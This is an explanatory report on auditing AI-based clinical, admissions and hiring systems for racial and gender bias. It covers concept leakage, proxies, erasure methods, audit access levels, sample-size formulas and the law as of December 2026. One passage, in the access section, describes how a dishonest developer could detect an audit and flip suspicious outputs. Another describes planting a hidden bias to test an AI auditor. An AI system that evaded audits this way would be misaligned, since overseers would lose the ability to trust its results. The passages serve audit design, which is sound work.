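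Dialect matters more for patients' messages and application essays than for discharge notes, which clinicians write. For example, the admissions rubric scored essays on grammar. Even if it followed its instructions correctly, a scorer that counts departures from standard English would mark regular features of AAVE as errors.

A scorer can also interpret some dialects less accurately than others. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that models answered exam questions less accurately when the questions were in African American English, with average drops of 15.5% in social science and 18.2% in the humanities. These errors can raise some scores and lower others, cancelling out in the average, so the auditor also needs human labels to compare accuracy between groups.

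### What graded scores give away

Concept scores can carry information beyond what the concepts' names describe, which is called leakage. Feng and colleagues give the example of a bird with a blue breast and a grey head. Asked whether the bird has a grey breast, a person would answer no, or 0. A model that gives graded scores might give 0.2, and a second model could use that 0.2 as evidence that the head is grey. In a hospital, scores of 0.1 and 0.2 for "lives alone" both amount to no, but the difference between them could partly reflect the patient's race.

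Training can make leakage worse. Many concept bottlenecks learn to score the concepts and predict the outcome at the same time, so training favours any extra information in the scores that improves the prediction. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. Training may add information about the spread to the aggressiveness score. A doctor who then corrects that score will unknowingly change the model's estimate of whether the cancer has spread.

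Leaked information can be directly about a social group. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that predicts whether the person in a photograph is male encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

Checking the accuracy of concept scores doesn't reveal whether a model relies on extra information in them. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, and both had essentially perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the final task. The researchers then replaced the predicted concept scores with the correct values. One model did as well as a predictor trained on correct values from the start, but the other fell 67 percentage points short because it had relied on the extra information.

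#### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues propose two measures. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) compares how much the predicted score ĉᵢ and the true value cᵢ of a concept reveal about the outcome y:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the total uncertainty about the outcome, so the result lies between 0 and 1. Interconcept leakage (ICL) is the equivalent measure for the information two concepts carry about each other. Both measures were close to zero for models that used only yes/no scores and learned the concepts separately from the task.

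A low leakage value doesn't always mean that a model's concepts explain its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both measures for four designs trained on images. A standard concept bottleneck had a CTL of 0.052, and the leakiest design had 0.108. The design with the lowest value, 0.002, predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores don't explain the prediction.

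Neither measure involves social groups, but an auditor can put group membership in place of the outcome. In practice, this means training a classifier to predict the group from all the concept scores together and testing it on new notes. The auditor does this with graded scores, with the same scores rounded to yes or no, and with careful readers' answers. The results might look like this:

| Input to the classifier | AUC for predicting the group |
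|---|---|
| Readers' yes/no answers | 0.62 |
| Scorer's answers, rounded to yes or no | 0.66 |
| Scorer's graded scores | 0.81 |

The groups in this invented example differ on some of the concepts, so even correct answers predict the group better than chance. The rise from 0.62 to 0.66 suggests that the scorer makes different mistakes about the two groups. The rise to 0.81 comes from differences that rounding removes. Some of these differences may be legitimate, because a graded pain score can distinguish severe from mild pain, and one group may be in more pain. The auditor can check this by having readers rate severity on the same scale and seeing whether their ratings predict the group as well as the scorer's do.

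Rounding the scores is the simplest remedy for leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes it as an ad hoc limit on how much information can pass through them. But a long list of yes/no answers can still reveal a lot. In the "non-compliant" example, the AUC for predicting which version of a note the scorer read from that one answer is only 0.525. A hundred unrelated questions with the same gap of 12% against 17% would together reach an AUC of about 0.84. Real questions overlap, so the AUC would rise more slowly, but some systems have thousands of questions.

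Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, show how small scores add up. Their model recognised 200 everyday activities in photographs from graded scores on concepts listed by GPT-3. For one picture of someone frying food, 332 concepts contributed to the prediction. The largest contributions came from sensible concepts, such as "a stove" and "a kitchen". But the smallest 307 contributions had about as much combined influence as the top eight, and removing those 307 changed the model's answer to "cooking".

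The team measured bias as how much the model's answers revealed about people's gender beyond what its accuracy would predict. This excess was 8.7% for an ordinary network on the same image embeddings and 8.2% for the concept model, so naming the features reduced bias very little. Setting all but each picture's highest concept scores to zero lowered the excess to 7.8%. Training the system against a second network that predicted gender from its answers reduced it to 6.3%. Accuracy was 42.7%, compared with 44.1% for the ordinary network.

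#### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign if the model still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts. When the list of concepts is incomplete, a model that can use only those concepts will be less accurate, and its explanations will also be incomplete. The paper argues that developers can train a model to respond properly to corrections by also minimising its errors when all the concept values are correct.

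This argument is reasonable for a bird classifier but weaker for a model that makes decisions about patients, because nobody can tell from the scores whether the leaked information concerns the severity of an illness or the patient's race. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that models can exploit misleading correlations in ways that harm fairness, but sets the issue aside as a general problem of neural networks, which an auditor can't do. If a hospital needs the extra accuracy, it would be safer to look for the missing concept and add it to the list by name.

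### Accurate scores that stand in for a group

Even if the list is good, the scorer makes no mistakes and nothing leaks, a concept can still be a proxy, meaning that it predicts membership of a group without naming the group. To find proxies, Tong and colleagues trained their concept model to predict gender instead of the activity and looked at the concepts with the largest weights. Those for men included "a necktie", "a surgeon" and "a football", and those for women included "a blouse", "a nurse" and "a blow dryer".

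A nurse's uniform is harder to remove from the list of concepts than a necktie because it helps to identify some activities. Tong and colleagues had a language model pick out the 46 most biased concepts, then deleted them and retrained the activity classifier, but it was no fairer. They suspect that it had learned to use gender information leaking through the remaining concepts. When they set the same 46 concepts to zero in the original classifier without retraining it, bias fell by only 0.3 points and accuracy fell by about 0.6 points.

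Testing whether the scores predict a patient's group can't distinguish a proxy from a legitimate difference. Suppose kidney disease and missed appointments each appear in 30% of group A's notes and 20% of group B's. Each concept then predicts the group with an AUC of 0.55, and if they have equal weights, they contribute equally to the gap in risk scores. But kidney disease makes patients ill, while a missed appointment may result from poor bus service or an inflexible employer. The purpose of the risk score also matters. Missed appointments are a sensible input for deciding who is offered free transport, but a troubling one for deciding who gets a transplant.

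To check why a concept has its weight, an auditor can refit the model with group membership as an extra input. If the concept's weight changes a lot, the concept was partly a proxy for the group. In the public service example from the admissions experiment, adding gender would correct the weight from 1.4 to the fair value of 2. This works because the bias in those labels depended only on gender. If past reviewers had undervalued public service for all applicants, the weight would still be wrong after refitting.

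An auditor with access to a model's activations can test whether a suspected proxy affects the output because the model infers group membership from it. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one nearby (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured applicants linked to the historically Black colleges. The gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the race direction from their main experiment. This suggests that the models had inferred race from the college and weren't just responding to its reputation, provided that the direction represents race and little else.

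### Removing the group from the representation

If so many features reveal the group, it is tempting to delete that information directly. Linear concept erasure does this by editing the embeddings. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, explain a method called LEACE, which finds the matrix P that solves

minimise E‖PX − X‖², subject to Cov(PX, G) = 0

X is a text's embedding and G is the information to remove, such as the patient's gender. The first part of the formula keeps the edit as small as possible. The condition requires that no number in the edited embedding correlates with gender, so men's and women's notes have the same average embedding. A linear classifier, which predicts from a weighted sum of these numbers, then can't predict gender any better than a guess that ignores the embedding.

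Fan and colleagues used the method to remove information about the language or source of documents, and it worked very well. In one search task across languages, it raised the share of correct top results from 18% to 83%.

A nonlinear classifier may still be able to predict the group after linear erasure. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, which are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) equally often for group A and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) equally often for group B. Both groups average (0, 0), so there is no correlation to remove and linear erasure changes nothing. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every note in group A and −1 for every note in group B.

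Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that erasure can distort content related to the erased information, so removing gender might also alter how an embedding represents pregnancy. They add that unwanted differences remain if nobody has labelled them.

#### Are identities encoded linearly?

In April 2026, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer tested whether language models encode many different identities linearly (*Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*). They took embeddings from 11 model families and eight datasets, covering groups defined by gender, ethnicity, religion and other traits. For each combination, they trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to detect the group. The linear classifier did slightly better on average.

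However, the neural network did better on Jigsaw (a large set of online comments), on tweets labelled for African American English, and with some models, such as Llama 3.2 1B. Schröder and colleagues recommend linear methods as the first choice, with careful checks in each case.

This result is more useful for finding group information than for proving that it has been removed. Both classifiers used complete embeddings. A linear classifier can match a neural network on complete embeddings even if they also contain nonlinear traces of group information, which the network could still use after the linear traces are erased. An auditor therefore needs to retrain both kinds of classifier after erasure.

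#### Removing gendered words from patient notes

An older experiment shows that a weak test can easily make removal look successful. In *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) deleted 20 gendered words, such as pronouns, from about 1,300 patient records, then trained BERT to predict each patient's gender. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

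| Text and training | BERT | Clinical version of BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original notes, one pass through the data | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Gendered words removed, one pass | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Gendered words removed, ten passes | 0.88 | 0.56 |

The notes seemed to contain no information about gender after BERT had trained on them for one pass, but after ten passes it had recovered almost all of that information from other words. A model's failure to predict the group is therefore weak evidence that the text contains no information about it if the model was trained only briefly.

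Minot and colleagues also used word frequencies to choose which words to delete from MIMIC-III notes. Removing the 268 most gendered words lowered the score for predicting gender to about 0.2 and barely affected the prediction of most diagnoses. They had to remove far more words before gender prediction fell to chance, and at that level some diagnosis predictions became much worse, especially for urinary tract infections, which are more common in women.

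#### Conflicting results on race inside models

Attempts to remove information about a social group from a model's internal activity have had mixed results. Ablating race latents left most of the racial gap in the clinical tasks Ahsan and Wallace tested, and reweighting a toxicity classifier's concepts reduced its sensitivity to identity terms by only about half. Karvonen and Marks had much more success with hiring, where the same edit worked across different company descriptions and levels of selectivity.

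Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found that race representations often don't generalize. They asked Gemma 2B to admit or reject invented university applicants whose names suggested a race. Their bias score is 0 if race never changes a decision and 50 if every applicant would be accepted under two of the four races and rejected under the other two. They then searched for the part of the model's activity that represented race. Replacing its contents with an average over all races reduced the score from 13.5 to 5.8.

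The same edit worked on hiring decisions, where it lowered the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7. It failed when the university applications were written as bulleted lists instead of sentences. The score still fell, from 9.5 to 3.1, but only because Gemma accepted about 4% of applicants instead of 41%, and a model that rejects everyone gets a perfect score. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the edit did no better than a crude one that averaged everything in that layer across applicants. Results for Llama 3.2 3B were weaker still.

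The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Karvonen and Marks used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, while Nguyen and Tan used models with two or three billion, which may represent race less consistently. Karvonen and Marks also made a small edit in every layer and at every token, moving two directions to a neutral midpoint. Nguyen and Tan edited a single layer at the last token, but changed 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions there. They had chosen those dimensions because changing them altered the model's decisions, so they may have contained information about the admissions task as well as race. Completely removing them in the hiring task made Gemma reject everyone, and so did removing 500 random dimensions.

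The method matters even for larger models. Karvonen and Marks found that setting the race and gender directions to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Nobody has run both methods on the same models and prompts, so it isn't clear whether model size or method matters more.

A hospital or university that wants to use such an edit should test it on its own documents, in the format it will use and with both explicit and indirect signs of the group. It should compare the edit with a random edit of the same size. Because a broken model can appear fair, it should also check that the edit preserves the overall acceptance rate and the accuracy of the decisions.

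## Auditing a system in service and reporting the result

A hospital that buys a risk score rarely gets the model's weights, which limits the tests an auditor can run. The vendor can also update the model after the audit, which can make the results out of date.

### What each level of access allows

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines access by what an investigator can obtain. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and other observable behaviour. A company that deploys someone else's model typically has grey-box access, which adds logs, prompts and any documents the system retrieves. White-box access includes the weights and training data. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds outside-the-box access, which covers documentation, code and the developer's test results.

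People use labels such as "white-box" inconsistently. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) points out that access to a model's logits sometimes counts as white-box, even though an auditor can have the logits without seeing the weights. Listing what the auditor could see is clearer than using a label.

| What the auditor can see | Concept methods this allows | What remains unknown |
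|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | Correspondence experiments, and a linear model that predicts the decisions from a separate scorer's answers to written questions | Shifts too small to change a decision |
| Scores or logits | The same methods with more precision, and a split of the group gap by concept | Whether the model itself represents the concepts |
| Embeddings | Probes for group membership, questions answered from the embedding, anchor texts, linear erasure | How the rest of the system uses the embedding |
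| Weights and activations | SAE latents, ablation and steering in the audited model | Which text the association came from |
| Training data and checkpoints | Corpus searches and comparisons before and after training | What staff do with the output |

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can show that notes mentioning drug use get higher risk scores, but not that the network represents drug use internally. Embeddings can mislead an auditor because some vendors sell an embedding service alongside a chatbot, and the two may run on different networks. If they do, an auditor who finds that the embeddings reveal a patient's race has learned nothing about the chatbot.

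According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers often have only black-box access, while a developer's own staff may have full access. The level of access affects how convincing an audit is. *Access Denied* (2025) attributes many disputes over audit methods to auditors' limited access.

Limited access also makes cheating easier for a dishonest developer, who could detect an audit and flip the suspicious outputs. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that faking many layers of activations consistently is much harder, although the auditor needs a good probe and many samples to detect the faking. The paper also found that access, data and computing power can partly substitute for one another, so an auditor with less access may be able to compensate by testing more cases.

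A hospital can test whether its audit would find a bias by planting one. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) used this design with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, as the auditor. GPT-6 Astra could send patient data to a prediction model and get back log-odds, but could not see weights or files. The researchers hid the planted flaws in the tool that returned the answers, and checked beforehand that flawed and clean versions of all 32 models answered in the same form. For a bias audit, someone other than the auditor could add 0.2 to the log-odds whenever a note describes the patient as Black. If the audit misses this planted bias, its failure to find bias in the real system is only weak evidence that the system is unbiased.

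### From an open model to a closed one

A latent found in Gemma 2 is a direction in that model's activations, so it has no meaning in a closed model, which has different activations. Ahsan and Wallace needed a separate SAE even for the larger version of Gemma 2.

Findings about one model's outputs may not apply to another model either, and even the direction of the bias can differ. In Gao and colleagues' hiring test, one model favoured white names and several others favoured Black names.

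An open model is still useful for choosing tests to run on a closed model. For example, an auditor could vary race together with a mention of prison, a test based on Gemma 2's latent. If the closed model's scores change, that is evidence about the closed model itself.

### An audit designed like a clinical trial

*A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (Gondara, Simkin and Devji, 2024) describes an early audit of a language model in routine use. The cancer registry in British Columbia records tumours from pathology reports. Its older rule-based software flagged about 127,000 reports a year as describing a tumour the registry should record, and about 38,000 of these were false alarms. The registry introduced a language model to sort the flagged reports.

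For the audit, the team had both the model and human experts classify a random sample of flagged reports. The experts had one minute per report and couldn't see the model's or the older software's decisions.

The team used an equivalence trial, a design for showing that two treatments work about equally well. An ordinary test starts by assuming no difference, so an audit with too few cases tends to make a system look fine. An equivalence trial starts by assuming a difference of at least δ, and the system passes only if the data rule that out. The registry set δ at 2 percentage points and calculated the sample size as

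N = 2 × [(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) / δ]² × p(1 − p)

Here p is the experts' expected accuracy, 98%. Both z values are 1.96, for a 5% significance level and 97.5% power (the probability that the trial succeeds if the two are equivalent). The result is 2 × (3.92 / 0.02)² × 0.98 × 0.02, or 1,506 reports.

| | Accuracy on reportable tumours | Accuracy on other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Test before deployment | 98% | 90% |
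| First audit | 85% | 70% |

The model failed by a wide margin. The team had included too many rare kinds of non-reportable tumour in the training data. The test reports came from the same collection, so the test couldn't reveal the problem. The team had also tuned the model's cutoffs to that collection. They retrained a simpler system on 40,000 randomly chosen reports, and it passed a second audit with accuracy close to its new test results of 98% and 92%. The 2-point margin seems to have applied only to reportable tumours, since 92% is well below the accuracy expected of the experts.

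The audit tested accuracy rather than bias. It relied on the experts' judgements being correct and couldn't find tumours that the older software had missed. But its design suits a bias audit well, because an auditor can compare the model with experts separately for each group, or instead compare the model's outputs on two versions of the same note.

The registry divided the sample into twelve monthly parts to spread the work. Each part has about 126 reports and takes about two hours of an expert's time. If true accuracy is 98%, a monthly estimate has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The registry would therefore notice a fall to 85% quickly, but would need most of a year's data to detect a 2-point decline.

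More recent evidence comes from WISeR, a pilot in which Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the share approved rose to 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The AI wasn't necessarily wrong each time, because it may have passed doubtful cases to people. The figures aren't split by race or gender, so an auditor can't use them to check whether reviewers had to reverse the AI more often for one group.

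### How many pairs an audit needs

Suppose a hospital uses a model to rate how urgently each discharged patient needs a phone call, from 0 to 10. An auditor makes two versions of each note that differ only in the patient's stated race. The number of pairs needed to detect an average difference Δ is

n = [(z₀.₉₇₅ + z₀.₈₀) × σ / Δ]²

σ is the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions, which the auditor can estimate from a small pilot. The z values, 1.96 and 0.84, correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. If σ is 1 point and the auditor wants to detect a gap of 0.15 points, then

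n = (2.80 / 0.15)² ≈ 349 pairs

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many pairs, about 1,396. Each pair has to come from a different note, because rerunning one note measures the randomness in the model's output without showing how the model treats other patients.

Pairing greatly reduces the sample size an auditor needs. If the auditor compared real Black and white patients instead, differences in illness and age would add to the variation. With a standard deviation of 2 points between patients, detecting the same gap would require about 2,791 patients in each group, and any difference found might still not be due to race.

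With 80% power, one in five audits would miss a real gap of 0.15. To claim that any gap is smaller than 0.15, the auditor needs an equivalence test. At the same significance level and power, this test requires about 381 pairs if the true gap is zero.

Yes/no decisions usually require more pairs. The variance of the difference is the share of pairs in which the decision changes minus the square of the net gap. If 10% of decisions change and the net gap is 2 percentage points, the auditor needs

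n = 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.02²) / 0.02² ≈ 1,955 pairs

A model that often changes its answer after any small edit needs an even larger sample, because random changes hide the effect of race.

### Small groups and combinations of groups

A correspondence experiment can present any suitable note as being about a patient from a small group, so the group's size doesn't limit the number of pairs. But measuring error rates and scorer accuracy requires real patients from that group. In an invented example with rates close to NYUTron's, a hospital has 10,000 discharges a year, 11% of patients return, and a model catches 82% of the returns.

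| Group | Discharges per year | Expected returns | 95% margin of error for the share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest racial group | 6,000 | 660 | ±3 points |
| Racial group with 2% of discharges | 200 | 22 | ±16 points |
| Women over 75 in the smaller group | 20 | 2 | No useful estimate |

The model could miss twice as many returns in the smaller group, and the audit might not detect it. The hospital can combine several years of data or work with other hospitals, provided they all use the same version of the model. If the sample is still too small, the report should state that the audit couldn't assess the group, because "no significant difference" would be true but misleading.

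Auditors who test race and gender separately can miss bias that affects combinations of the two. Suppose a model scores Black women and white men 0.2 points too low, and Black men and white women 0.2 points too high. If the four groups are the same size, the average racial and gender gaps in these errors are both zero.

Testing every combination also produces false alarms. Four racial groups, two genders and four age bands make 32 combinations. If an auditor compares 31 of them with the remaining one at the 5% level, one or two comparisons will probably look significant even if the model is fair. Dividing the 5% threshold by 31 solves this, but increases the sample in the phone call example from 349 pairs per comparison to about 710. It is often better to choose a few combinations in advance and use any differences found in the rest only to decide what to test next.

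### Testing again after an update

An update can change a system's bias even if the product keeps its name. The vendor may replace the model, and the hospital may change the prompt, the cutoff for a phone call or the template for discharge notes. Moving the same model to a different technical setup can also change its answers, as Young and Matthews found with Gemma 3.

The auditor should keep the original pairs and run them through the new version, along with some fresh ones in case the vendor has tuned the model to the old set. The auditor should then compare the versions using the change in each pair's difference. Suppose the racial gap was 0.16 points before an update and 0.09 after it, with 349 pairs whose differences had a standard deviation of 1 in both versions. The first gap is statistically significant (p = 0.003) and the second isn't (p = 0.09), so the vendor might announce that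 the update fixed the problem. But if the differences correlate at 0.5 between versions, the improvement of 0.07 could easily be chance (p = 0.19).

Concept methods need retesting too. Retraining can change what activates a latent, so the auditor has to check the SAE's reconstruction and the latent's label again. A new scorer can change the measured concepts even when the audited model stays the same.

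### Legal duties in December 2026

#### US health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. One regulation under it, 45 CFR 92.210, covers "patient care decision support tools", which include any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. The regulation prohibits hospitals from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through these tools (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024, official text current to July 2026). Since May 2025, hospitals have also had a continuing duty to make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools whose inputs measure one of these traits, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

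The regulation doesn't specify a method. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools Including AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, notes that the health department encourages written policies, monitoring and staff training. A hospital could offer concept-level evidence as part of its reasonable efforts, but doesn't have to. It is also unclear whether notes fed to a model count as an input that "measures" race just because some of them mention it. Named features make this easier to settle when one of them is race. A proxy such as missed appointments might not trigger the duty to identify the tool, though the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

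Two recent changes affect the legal value of an audit. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains that in 2026 the health department stopped using disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers race and national origin. Section 1557 relies partly on Title VI, so unequal outcomes alone probably now provide weaker grounds for a federal case about race. This makes a correspondence experiment, which tests for unequal treatment, relatively more useful. IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026), a notice from a benefits organisation, reports that a federal court also vacated provisions of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. An audit for misgendering in patients' notes may therefore go beyond what the federal rule requires.

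Federal transparency rules are about to weaken. Since January 2025, certified health record software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including its intended population, training data, validation and known risks. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule from ONC, the federal office for health IT, cuts back the certification programme. Nonalgorithmic reports that it removes both requirements from December 28, 2026. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened this information and that compliance was costly. Critics replied that its main readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. For audits, the critics have the better argument, because an auditor needs the intended population and validation results to design a test. Hospitals can still require this information in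 their contracts, including after each update.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to cause discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, university admissions and emergency triage, as well as AI in many medical devices.

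Auditors often need sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, to measure bias. Article 10 of the Act allows developers to process this data only when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Developers can use concept-level evidence in this work, but the Act doesn't require it.

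The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties in uses such as hiring and admissions, and August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. An auditor should check the amended text for the date that applies to their system.

#### New York City's hiring law

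New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Under the law, an employer can't use an automated tool to substantially assist a hiring or promotion decision unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.80. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but the auditor may leave out a category with less than 2% of the data. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result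 and keep using the tool.

An employer may publish concept-level evidence alongside these ratios, but not in place of them. This evidence would help explain a low ratio, which could come from a biased scorer, a proxy or a real difference in qualifications.

### What the audit report should contain

A useful report includes enough detail for another auditor to repeat the test and for a hospital to tell whether the result applies to its own system. The table continues the invented example of the phone calls.

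| Part of the report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System version | Model 3.2 with the prompt of November 2, 2026. Patients with a score of 7 or more get a call. |
| Access | Scores and prompts, but no embeddings or weights. |
| Population | 400 notes, chosen at random from adult medical discharges between January and June 2026. |
| Concept list | Full wording of 120 yes/no questions, which clinicians fixed before the test. |
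| Scorer accuracy by group | For "drug use", 3% false positives for Black patients and 2% for white patients, based on 500 notes without drug use from each group. |
| Swap tests | Black versions scored 0.04 points higher on average (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.14). Nine patients got a call only in the Black version and seven only in the white version. Paraphrases changed 15 decisions. |
| Untested signals | Names, dialect, need for an interpreter, and combinations of race and age. |

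The report should also include the test pairs, if privacy rules allow, and list any tests the auditor ran but didn't use. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the auditor tried several concept lists and chose the most favourable one.

These results support only the claim that, in version 3.2, changing a patient's stated race from white to Black shifts the average urgency score by less than 0.15 points on adult medical discharge notes. The system could still be racially biased in other ways, such as by responding to a patient's need for an interpreter or giving too little weight to an illness that doctors record less carefully in Black patients. The audit also can't rule out a small effect on who gets a call, because 400 pairs are too few to detect a 2-point gap in decisions.
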